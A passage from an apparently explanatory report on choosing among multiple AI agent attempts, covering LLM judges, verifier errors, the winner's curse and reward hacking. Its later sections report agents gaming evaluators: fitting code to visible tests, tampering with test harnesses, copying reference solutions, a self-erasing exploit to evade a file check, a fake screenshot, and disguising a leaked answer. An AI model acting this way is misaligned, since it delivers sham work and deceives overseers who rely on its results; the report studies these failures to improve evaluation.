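Comparing pairs does not seem to be enough by itself. In nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark for which Guan and Du report both methods, a judge asked only which solution was better did worse than judges that looked at each attempt alone but had specific aspects to check. Singh and colleagues' advantage for pairs therefore may not hold against a well-designed judge that sees one attempt at a time. Comparing pairs on specific aspects did best but requires more calls. The tournament takes 70, each covering two attempts, compared with 40 for judging eight attempts singly on five aspects.

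A knockout can also eliminate a correct attempt early. When a correct attempt met a wrong one, the majority of judges preferred the correct one in 78% to 92% of matches, depending on the model and the benchmark. At 80%, a lone correct attempt among eight would win all three of its matches with probability 0.8³, or 51%, if the judges' errors in different matches are independent. Random choice would find it 12.5% of the time. Most problems in the study had several correct attempts, so eliminating one seldom mattered, but the study included no coding tasks.

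### Judging whole agent runs

A coding agent's attempt can run to dozens of commands with their outputs, and the decisive mistake may be in one of them. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, give Gemini 2.5 Flash the full records of two attempts and ask it to score both. In a conventional version of this set-up the two scores tied in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. The team breaks most ties by using information that the written score leaves out. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and these give an average:

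score = Σ P(v) · v

where v runs over the points on the scale. If the model gives one attempt a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, the average is 4.9. For another attempt with chances of 60% and 40% it is 4.6, although the model would most likely write 5 for both.

In one task, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. The correct attempt compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database, while the failed attempt tested only on a database it had made itself. A judge scored the two attempts 100 times on a five-point scale. Its written scores tied 88 times and favoured the correct attempt 12 times, so breaking ties by coin flip would have made it right about 56 times. On a 20-point scale, the average score favoured the correct attempt 77 times and the failed one 23 times.

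Kwok and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 five times on each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A single attempt solved 83.1% of the tasks, and a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. Their selector reached 86.5%, closing about 38% of that gap. They also tested selection on SWE-bench Verified, using the mixed group of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models averaged 76.1%, and a perfect selector would have reached 84.4%. Their selector reached 78.2%, closing 25% of the gap, but that was only 1.4 points above the 76.8% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored alone.

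Judges also find some faults in a run much more easily than others. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests language-model judges on 292 web-task attempts labelled by human experts. On a scale where 100% means finding every case with no false alarms, the judges scored 84% to 90% at noticing that an agent was repeating itself, but only 27% to 34% at noticing unintended side effects. The second result is rough because side effects were rare in this set. Still, a judge that misses them could select an attempt that fixes a hotel's booking system but also deletes old records.

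### Errors that more judging does not remove

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask it several times and average the scores. Kwok and colleagues found that 16 judgments instead of one raised the share of correct comparisons from 74.7% to 77.5%, with most of the gain coming from the first few repeats. Buvanesh and colleagues explain why the gain runs out. Let p be the probability that a judging procedure scores a particular wrong attempt at least as high as a particular correct one. Then

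p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which measures how much the ranking changes between runs of the procedure.

Suppose a judge usually scores the correct hotel fix above one of the rounding fixes but below the other, because that one comes with a more convincing explanation. In a single round, it might get the first pair wrong 30% of the time and the second pair 60%. If its average scores follow the same order, averaging over many rounds will remove the variance and bring the first error rate close to 0% and the second close to 100%.

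Buvanesh and colleagues had two models each judge 128 of their own attempts per problem in maths, coding and puzzles. They put the attempts into random groups of four, scored each group in a single call, and repeated this with new groups. On maths and puzzles, this method beat the best result from single scores or Singh and colleagues' tournament by 2 to 7 points, and on coding it roughly matched it. But accuracy levelled off at an average of 14.3 points below coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. The team extrapolated that if the judging continued, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern on Terminal-Bench 2.1, levelling off about 9 points below the coverage of eight attempts.

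The two teams disagree about which attempts to compare. Singh and colleagues solved 76.3% of 131 coding problems when they paired attempts with similar records and 72.5% when they paired attempts at random, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random groups gave more stable rankings for the same amount of judging, probably because close comparisons are harder and their results vary more. But on coding problems, Singh and colleagues' pairing had lower bias. Random groups may therefore be better when the amount of judging is limited, while close comparisons may still help when more is possible.

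### Judges from the same family

Many of these judges were the same model that made the attempts, or came from the same family. This can bias the judging in two ways, one of which is self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise their own output and rate it more highly. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) warns that this effect may be present in its own results, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged some agent records that it had produced itself.

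Self-preference does the most harm when the attempts come from different models. If Claude, Gemini and GPT each fix the hotel's bug and Claude is the judge, Claude's fix may win because it looks familiar to the judge. If all five fixes come from Claude and the judge favors them equally, their ranking doesn't change. The bias would still matter if the developer asked the judge whether any of the fixes was good enough to use.

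A judge that shares the agents' blind spots is a problem even when all the attempts come from one model. If an agent rounds to the nearest night because it fails to account for late arrivals, a judge from the same model family may do the same. The judge will then miss the mistakes its family tends to make, and repeating the judgment will not help. As the last section showed, models from one company are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

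Using a different model as the judge only partly removes the bias. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), measured how much models' mistakes overlap and found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Developers need a judge that makes different mistakes from the model it is judging. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-4B's judgments of its own work with those of other models and found that this can reduce the bias.

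### Choosing at every step

All the selectors so far choose among finished attempts, so they can never do better than coverage. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies best-of-N to each step instead. One model, the generator, proposes N next actions. A second model reads the task, the record so far and the proposed actions, then picks one. Only that action runs, and the generator then proposes N more. This can lead the agent to solutions it would rarely reach alone. It also works where there is only one environment, such as a user's own computer.

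The team used two generators, K2-Horizon-375B and Qwen3.6-35B, and two selectors, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each combination made four attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 356 attempts per combination. The table shows how many passed, how much text the generator and selector wrote together compared with the generator alone, and how many passing attempts a later check labelled as reward hacking.

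| Generator | N | Selector | Passed | Pass rate | Output text | Labelled as hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | none | 261 | 73.3% | 1.0× | 2 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | Kimi K3 | 278 | 78.1% | 3.6× | 3 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | DeepSeek | 277 | 77.8% | 3.9× | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | Kimi K3 | 275 | 77.2% | 5.6× | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | DeepSeek | 271 | 76.1% | 6.3× | 2 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | none | 169 | 47.5% | 1.0× | 2 |
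| Qwen3.6 | 4 | Kimi K3 | 189 | 53.1% | 5.2× | 3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | DeepSeek | 187 | 52.5% | 5.7× | 2 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | Kimi K3 | 207 | 58.1% | 8.2× | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | DeepSeek | 186 | 52.2% | 8.7× | 1 |

Two options per step gave about the same result as one, while four raised the pass rate by about five points for both generators. Going from four to eight helped only when Kimi K3 selected among Qwen3.6's options. In the other three combinations of selector and generator, the pass rate fell slightly, by amounts that could be chance.

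With selection, attempts took 40% to 50% fewer steps, partly because the selectors avoided actions that only read files or repeated a failed command. K2-Horizon improved mainly because it ran out of room for its record less often, and Qwen3.6 mainly because it submitted fewer wrong solutions. One task allowed at most 30 files or folders in any directory, but in three of four ordinary attempts Qwen3.6 put 330 in a single directory. At the corresponding step, Kimi K3 chose a script that kept to the limit at every level and rejected one that would have exceeded it.

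Both selectors were stronger agents than the generators. In public tests with different agent software, Kimi K3 passes about 88% of these tasks by itself. Bhandari and colleagues give two figures for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 82% and 90%. A user with access to either model would probably get better results by giving it the task directly. The selector also wrote 67,000 to 125,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, while the generators wrote 72,000 and 50,000 in an ordinary attempt. The team did not try a selector weaker than the generator, so the gain may come largely from a strong model steering a weaker one.

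A selector that rewards apparent progress might also favour shortcuts, so the team checked all 2,300 passing attempts for reward hacking. An AI judge that could see the tests, the reference solution and the full record of each attempt labelled 17 as reward hacking. The rate was 0.9% without selection and 0.7% with it. In three cases the agent made a program exit before it reached the code that crashed. In three others it downloaded the published source code and copied the fix.

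These counts suggest that selection did not cause a large increase in hacking, but they depend on what the judge could recognise. The judge was a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two selectors, so it may have accepted the same shortcuts. In one of the labelled attempts, the selector led the agent to the hack. The task was ambiguous, and the selector picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer. It then kept choosing actions that downloaded the code and read the reference solution, although its instructions asked for "correct, genuine progress".

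## When does choosing among more attempts make the result worse?

In Bhandari and colleagues' test, choosing among up to eight actions at a time did not increase reward hacking. Larger numbers are riskier because every extra attempt is another chance for bad work to get a good score. How much this matters depends on the mistakes the evaluator makes.

The simplest evaluator only passes or fails each attempt. Suppose an attempt is correct and passes with probability c = 0.30, and is wrong and passes with probability w = 0.10. The other 60% of attempts fail. A developer who runs attempts until one passes gets a correct fix with probability

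c / (c + w) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

This figure is the same whether the first pass comes at the first attempt or the fiftieth, because every attempt has the same odds. Extra attempts only raise the chance that something passes:

P(at least one of k attempts passes) = 1 − (1 − c − w)^k

A single attempt produces a correct fix 30% of the time, a false pass 10% of the time, and nothing usable the other 60%. With ten attempts, the developer gets a correct fix about 75% of the time and a false pass about 25% of the time. More attempts cannot raise the rate of correct fixes above 75%.

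If the agent cannot solve the task at all, every passing attempt is a false success. If 2% of its attempts pass anyway, the developer gets a false success in 2% of cases with one attempt, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred. A single attempt would nearly always have failed visibly, and the developer would have known that the bug needed a person.

### Easy and hard tasks together

Let B be the value of a correct fix and C the cost of a false pass. If computing is free, k attempts at one task are worth

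(c · B − w · C) · (1 − (1 − c − w)^k) / (c + w)

Only the first bracket can be negative, and it does not contain k, so for a task with known odds, more attempts are either always or never worthwhile. In the 75% example, they are worthwhile as long as the harm from a bad fix is less than three times the benefit of a good one. A limit such as five attempts makes sense only because the developer usually doesn't know which tasks are hard.

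Suppose a firm has 100 bugs. On 80 of them, an agent's attempt is correct 60% of the time and the tests catch every wrong fix. The agent cannot solve the other 20, but 2% of its attempts at them pass the tests anyway.

| Attempts per bug | Correct fixes | False passes | Accepted fixes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 0.4 | 99% |
| 5 | 79.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| 10 | 80.0 | 3.7 | 96% |
| 100 | 80.0 | 17.3 | 82% |

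Going from ten attempts to a hundred adds almost no correct fixes and about 14 bad ones. The firm should stop after six attempts if a bad fix does as much harm as a good one does good, and after four if it does four times as much harm.

The firm can also use the number of attempts needed to get a pass to judge whether the fix is likely to be correct. In this example, a fix that passes on the first attempt is correct 99% of the time. If the first pass comes on the fifth attempt, the fix is correct 77% of the time, and on the tenth only 4%, because by then the bug is almost certainly one the agent cannot solve.

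Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They had each model write at least 200 programs per problem and accepted those that passed the benchmark's original tests. They then checked the accepted programs against HumanEval+, which adds many more tests. Weaker models produced more false passes. For some of them, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single program by GPT-4o:

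P(weak model correct | passes) < P(strong model correct)

When this holds, the weaker model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes. The gap came largely from problems whose original tests were poor. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other false passes mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. False passes also tended to be less readable, for instance by ignoring the naming style the prompt asked for.

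Stroebl and colleagues next gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty of between 0 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. At high enough penalties, it was best to make no attempts at all. The decline was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama models, and the team could not explain the difference.

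These results come from older models on simple problems, so the limit of five is not a guide for current agents. But the ceiling on accuracy applies to any evaluator that sometimes passes wrong answers. A program that checks formal proofs and never accepts a wrong one has no such ceiling, so very large numbers of attempts suit formal mathematics better than ordinary software.

### Why the winner's score is too high

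Many evaluators give a graded score, and the highest score wins. A simple model treats the score as true quality plus random noise:

s = q + e

Suppose q and e are independent and both follow the normal distribution, with the same spread. In units of the standard deviation of quality, the best of ten attempts has a score about 2.18 above average, but its quality is only about 1.09 above average. The other half of its lead is luck. In general,

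E[q | s] = s · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

where both q and s are measured from their averages and the σ² terms are the variances of quality and noise. Economists know this effect from auctions as the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

In this model, the developer still gains from every extra attempt. The winner's quality is 1.09 with ten attempts, 1.77 with a hundred and 2.29 with a thousand. The harm comes from treating the winning score as a measurement of quality.

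*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a case on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The site let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so the version with the top score is probably a better model, but its published score still includes some luck.

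Collecting new votes after the choice corrects this bias, because the new votes did not influence the choice. Having an AI judge score the chosen result again also corrects for luck, but not for the judge's consistent biases.

### Rare but very large errors

Very large errors are extremely rare with normally distributed noise, but other kinds of error can eliminate the whole gain from selection. Suppose a reward model scores 999 attempts in 1,000 perfectly. The remaining one contains an odd feature, such as a block of repeated text, that raises its score far above all the others. These inflated scores vary so much that quality has no effect on which is highest. The table shows the average quality of the winner, again in standard deviations above a single attempt.

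| Attempts | Choosing by true quality | Normal noise | One wild error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With up to a hundred attempts, the reward model with rare wild errors is clearly better than the noisy one. With 10,000, at least one attempt nearly always gets a wildly wrong score, and the winner is no better than a random attempt. An evaluation with ten attempts would hardly show the problem.

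Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed if very large values are much more common than under distributions such as the normal. When a score is extremely high and its error has a heavier tail than its quality, the error is almost certainly the reason. If error and quality are also independent, then as the score t grows,

E[q | s ≥ t] → E[q]

so choosing harder by the score eventually gains nothing.

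*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for training with human feedback, where developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If errors in the reward are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If they are heavy-tailed, some models get arbitrarily high scores despite the penalty while doing no better than the original. The reward models measured in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, but it warns that future evaluators may have heavy-tailed ones, because heavy tails are common in other kinds of real-world data.

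### How far selection can move the output

When N is small, best-of-N seldom returns a rare kind of error. If one attempt in 1,000 is a reward hack, best-of-five returns a hack at most 0.5% of the time, because the five attempts rarely include one. Best-of-1,000 could return one up to 63% of the time. Keeping N small helps only if hacks are rare to begin with, and training against the same evaluator can make them common.

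A standard measure of the overall shift is the *KL divergence*. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each answer and averages this over the selected answers. For best-of-n,

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. The two sides are equal if the possible answers are so varied that two attempts never get the same score.

The formula follows from the distribution of an answer's rank u, the share of the agent's possible answers that score lower. Without ties, a single attempt is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n attempts has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density is n · u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this density is log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. For the best of n, E[log u] = −1/n, so the average is log n − (n − 1)/n.

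The bound on KL divergence is 1.40 for ten attempts, 3.62 for a hundred and 5.91 for a thousand. A small divergence does not guarantee that the answers are still good. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.013 to the divergence, but if that answer's score is a million points too high, the average score rises by a thousand. This is how the models in Kwa and colleagues' proof get high scores despite the KL penalty.

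In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect with a large reward model standing in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected answers with the small models, and scored the winners with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score for best-of-n followed the curve

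R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the small model. The score rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks.

Because KL grows with the logarithm of n, small changes in the constants can greatly change the best number of attempts. If α/β = 4, the peak comes at about 150 attempts, and if α/β = 5, at about 1,400. On this curve, going somewhat past the peak loses little of the gain. With α/β = 4, a thousand attempts still achieve 95% of the maximum gain, but in the example with wild errors, a thousand attempts lose almost half of it. A developer who doesn't know how the evaluator's errors are distributed therefore can't tell how much of the gain would be lost by making too many attempts.

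### What theory proves about best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any selector can come to the average quality of a better model. They measure the reward model's accuracy by its average squared error on ordinary attempts:

ε² = E[(s − q)²]

They also use a number C, the average over the better model's answers of how many times likelier it is to give that answer than the agent is. (They call this "coverage", but it is different from pass@k.) For any selection method, they prove that there are cases in which the selected answer falls short of the better model's average quality by at least

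¼ · √(C · ε²)

Extra sampling cannot make up for an inaccurate reward model or an agent that rarely produces good answers. Best-of-N can do as well as any method if the developer picks the right N and no answer is much more likely under the better model than under the agent. If the condition on likelihood holds only on average, best-of-N can do worse than the best possible method. In either case, quality falls once N is too large. Huang and colleagues propose randomly rejecting some candidates to keep the final choice closer to the agent's ordinary answers. They prove that this method reaches the best possible result and does not get worse as N grows.

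Sriraman and Block replace average quality with win rate, and squared error with the rate ε at which the reward model puts two ordinary attempts in the wrong order. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N's win rate then falls short of the better model's by at most

N · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M, where M = N / log(1/ε)

E_M is the excess probability that the better model puts on answers it gives more than M times as often as the agent does. It shrinks as N grows, because the agent finds rarer answers with more attempts. The other part grows with N, because selection can make a misjudged answer up to N times as likely. Sriraman and Block also prove that no selector can do much better in every case, so best-of-N with the right N is optimal apart from the logarithm.

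The two results are compatible because they concern different goals. A selector that misses a rare and extremely valuable answer loses a lot of average quality but very little win rate. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Huang and colleagues also find best-of-N optimal with the right N. The difference matters for work such as designing a system or writing a report, where a few results may be exceptionally good or harmful. Sriraman and Block point out that even there, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the more complicated method in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, either in quality or by needing fewer attempts.

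Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the shape of the curve. If r(u) is the average true quality of answers at rank u, the winner's average quality is

Q(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

Under the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem, as the number of attempts (n) increases, the quality of the chosen result changes direction at most once. It can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline steadily. Despite its name, the theorem allows steady improvement.

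The theorem is stated for any bounded true quality, which is too broad. Suppose answers in the top 1% by score are right, the next 9% are polished but wrong, the next 40% are right, and the bottom half are wrong. One attempt is then right 41% of the time, best-of-three 63%, best-of-25 only 29%, and best-of-500 99%. The curve turns twice, first down and then back up. A single turn is certain only if r(u) changes direction no more than once. That is plausible for many reward models, but a developer who stops adding attempts at the first decline could miss a later improvement.

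### A robot that chooses by a faulty prediction

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests best-of-N on a simulated robot arm. A model proposes N short movements based on the same camera image and instruction. A simulator predicts what each would do and scores it, with equal weight on safety and progress. The robot makes the highest-scoring movement, and the process repeats. The researchers gave this simulator three kinds of error: random errors of about 10 cm in object positions, an arm that responds too weakly, and an arm that responds too strongly. They also scored the chosen movements with an error-free simulator, which served as the true reward.

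When the robot had to place a red apple and the simulator misjudged positions, the predicted score rose as the number of attempts (N) increased from 5 to 50, but the true reward of the same movements fell. With the same kind of error, the robot handed over a soda can in five of ten trials at N = 5 but only one of ten at N = 75.

The team picked these tasks after seeing the results, and most have only ten trials per setting. Across all 60 cases and all three kinds of error, selection helped slightly:

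| Selection | Completed the task safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, faulty simulator | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| N = 75, error-free simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

The faulty simulator therefore prevented much of the possible gain in safety but did not make the robot worse on average. An average can hide tasks on which more candidates make the result worse, as it would for the firm with 20 bugs that its agent cannot solve.

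Discarding every movement that the simulator predicts to be unsafe before choosing cannot remove a movement that wrongly looks safe, because the filter relies on the same faulty predictions. When Khattar and colleagues tried this with the position errors, the procedure still selected 95 unsafe movements with five candidates and 161 with 75. Some of this increase may come from 268 decisions that the count for five candidates leaves out because none of the five looked safe.

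### Choosing too early

Selecting among attempts before they are finished can also lower coverage. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested this with two small models that solved maths problems step by step. Another model scored their partial solutions, and the search continued only the highest-scoring ones. The paper compared this method with the same number of complete, separate attempts.

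On a set of school maths problems, with a scorer that checked each step, the search beat separate attempts by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. Separate attempts were ahead with 16 solutions, and led by about 5 points with 32. On the hardest level of a competition maths set, they led by 24 or 38 points with 32 solutions, depending on the scorer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches analysed, the search had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

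Bhandari and colleagues found gains from choosing at every step, but those gains came from selectors that were stronger agents than the generator. In the maths study, the scorers started from the same small models that wrote the solutions. A good selector therefore matters even more during the work than at the end, because a discarded partial solution cannot be recovered.

### Fewer attempts and softer selection

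The cheapest remedy is to make fewer attempts. To find the right number, a developer needs some attempts with both a score and a reliable measure of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses such a sample to calculate where true quality stops rising. For best-of-n, it solves

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The developer only has to do this once for each evaluator and kind of task, for example by having an expert examine a few hundred fixes. But the errors that matter most are rare. If one attempt in 1,000 gets a wildly wrong score, a sample of 300 will contain no such attempt about three quarters of the time.

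Instead of limiting the attempts, the developer can choose less sharply among them. *Soft best-of-N* picks attempt i with probability

P(i) = e^(λ · sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λ · sⱼ)

At λ = 0, soft selection gives every attempt the same chance of being chosen, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues tested it with a reward model that ranked answers perfectly except for the top 5%, which it ranked in reverse order. With about 50 or more attempts, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

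In the more realistic robot study, at N = 75 and with a simulated arm that responded more strongly than the real one, soft selection raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut safety violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. The gains were similar with the opposite error and small with errors in position. Khattar and colleagues report the best of several values of λ on the same cases, so the winner's curse inflates these figures somewhat. Soft selection with a faulty simulator also completed more tasks safely than strict selection with the error-free one (49.8%). Part of the benefit may therefore come from correcting the scoring rule, which covers only a few steps ahead, rather than the simulator's errors.

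Sriraman and Block suggest a simpler rule. Make N attempts, keep the top N/M by score, and pick one of those at random. With M = 10 and a hundred attempts, the developer picks at random from the ten highest scores. The number M then determines how hard the rule selects, and N only determines how accurately it finds the top tenth. They prove that the limit on the loss in win rate does not grow with N:

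E_M + M · ε + 1/N, up to a constant factor

In the earlier example with wild errors, this rule with M = 10 gives an average quality of about 1.7, whether the developer makes 100, 1,000 or 10,000 attempts. Ordinary best-of-N gives 2.27 with 100 attempts and nothing with 10,000. The rule reduces the possible gain but protects against a badly chosen N. But if 10% or more of the attempts exploit the evaluator, they could fill the whole top tenth, and choosing randomly among them would not help.

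### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, and choosing the highest score among hundreds of attempts tends to find such answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from the score. They train a small network on the agent's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts well on answers like those and badly on unusual ones, so its error can serve as a warning:

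adjusted score = s − λ · ‖P − T‖²

P is the network's prediction, T is the actual representation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards agents for exploring situations where such predictions fail. Training requires example tasks but no labels showing which answers are right.

The team had Llama-3.2-3B write up to 512 answers per problem and trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

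| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the combined score still lost 7.5 points between its best N and N = 512. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer did better on both of the other sets. The reward model's scores evidently did more harm than good there, so the experiment shows that the penalty can limit the damage from a poor evaluator, but it is weaker evidence of how much a good evaluator would gain.

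The penalty also relies on ordinary answers being safer than unusual ones. If most of an agent's fixes for the hotel's bug round to the nearest night, a network trained on them will rate rounding as ordinary. The penalty would then lower the score of the correct fix, which counts dates.

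## How do agents learn to satisfy the evaluator instead of doing the task?

The agents that rounded hotel stays to the nearest night passed the tests by accident. An agent can also find out what the evaluator checks and work towards that instead of the task. A model gets far more practice at this during training, because writing code just to pass the tests can earn full marks on thousands of unrelated tasks, while rounding works only for bugs like this one.

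### Forms of reward hacking in agent work

Agents that game coding tasks seem to do so most often by fitting their code to the visible tests. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team had an automated reviewer check the records of its model Qwen-Turbo on training tasks for seven kinds of behaviour that can lead to a pass without a real repair. The model passed 60% of its runs overall.

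| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30% | 52% |
| Searching the project's version history | 21% | 57% |
| Tailoring the fix to the evaluator | 9% | 56% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8% | 41% |
| Looking for a fix outside the project | 7% | 62% |
| Retrieving the finished solution | 4% | 72% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 4% | 47% |

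Some of these behaviours can be innocent. For example, programmers often read a project's history to understand a bug, and this becomes cheating only if the history contains the finished fix. The team had already removed later changes from the histories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it, which may be why most of the behaviours coincided with a below-average pass rate. Agents may also turn to shortcuts mainly when they are already failing, so the table doesn't show that tampering lowers an agent's chances of passing.

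Agents can tamper with the evaluator instead of improving their work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives the examples of deleting a failing test and altering the grading program while it runs. Some agents also hide what they did. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes cases from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. To get past a check for changed files, one agent wrote an exploit that erased itself after running.

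If the evaluator is a judge that reads the agent's work, the agent can hack it by writing what the judge rates highly. One agent in METR's cases submitted a fake screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished. Another had accidentally seen the correct answer to a question and widened its margin of error so that its answer would not look suspiciously precise.

Reward hacking, as defined here, doesn't require intent, but a model's written reasoning sometimes reveals it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Thaman's finding that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The reasoning can therefore show that a model chose an exploit deliberately without showing that the model considered it cheating.

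### How selection favours a rare hack

If each attempt at a task is a hack with probability h, independently of the others, then for a pool of n attempts

P(at least one hack) = 1 − (1 − h)^n

With h = 2%, a pool of five contains a hack 10% of the time and a pool of fifty 64% of the time. This can happen without the agents communicating, unlike the coordinated cheating of July 2026. As with coverage, the formula applies to one task at a time. If every attempt hacks the same 2% of tasks and no others, only 2% of pools contain a hack, whatever their size.

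A hack among the candidates does harm only if the selector picks it. When several correct fixes also pass every test, the hack is no more likely to be chosen than any of them. On hard tasks, honest attempts often earn only a partial score, so the selector picks a hack with a full score over them.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small file reader to an operating system. Agents see a specification and a set of tests that each check one feature. A second, hidden set checks whether the features work together, which the specification also requires. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

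The agent Codex worked on the compiler under AIDE, a search program that keeps many versions and extends the one with the highest visible score. Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version was essentially a 2,900-line table of ready-made answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it over the real compiler.

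An exploit can also be chosen because it finishes sooner. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, reports that attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. A developer who accepts the first attempt that passes would therefore often get an exploit before any honest attempt had finished.

### Training on the winners

Suppose a developer trains the next model to imitate the winner of each pool. In the worst case, a hack wins whenever there is one, and the new model copies the winners exactly. Each round of training then puts the previous hacking rate back into the pool formula, so after r rounds

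h_r = 1 − (1 − h₀)^(n^r)

With pools of five, a hacking rate of 1% becomes 4.9% after one round, 22% after two, 72% after three and 99.8% after four.

An evaluator that only passes or fails each attempt produces a milder result. In the earlier example, 30% of attempts were correct and 10% were false passes, so a model that copies the passing attempts will be correct 75% of the time. If the false passes are hacks, they rise from 10% to 25% of attempts, but correct answers rise by the same factor. Correctness falls only if training also shifts the mix of passing attempts towards hacks.

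Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens in reinforcement learning with an automatic evaluator that never changes. They call every wrong answer that the evaluator accepts a hack, so their results also cover accidental false passes. If p is the share of answers that the evaluator accepts, and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, then

share of correct answers = p · (1 − q)

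If the share of answers the evaluator accepts doubles from 40% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 25% to 70%, the model's average reward doubles, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 30% to 24%.

Under idealised training in very small steps, the mix changes as follows:

rate of change of log(q / (1 − q)) = p · (1 − p) · (L + q · D²)

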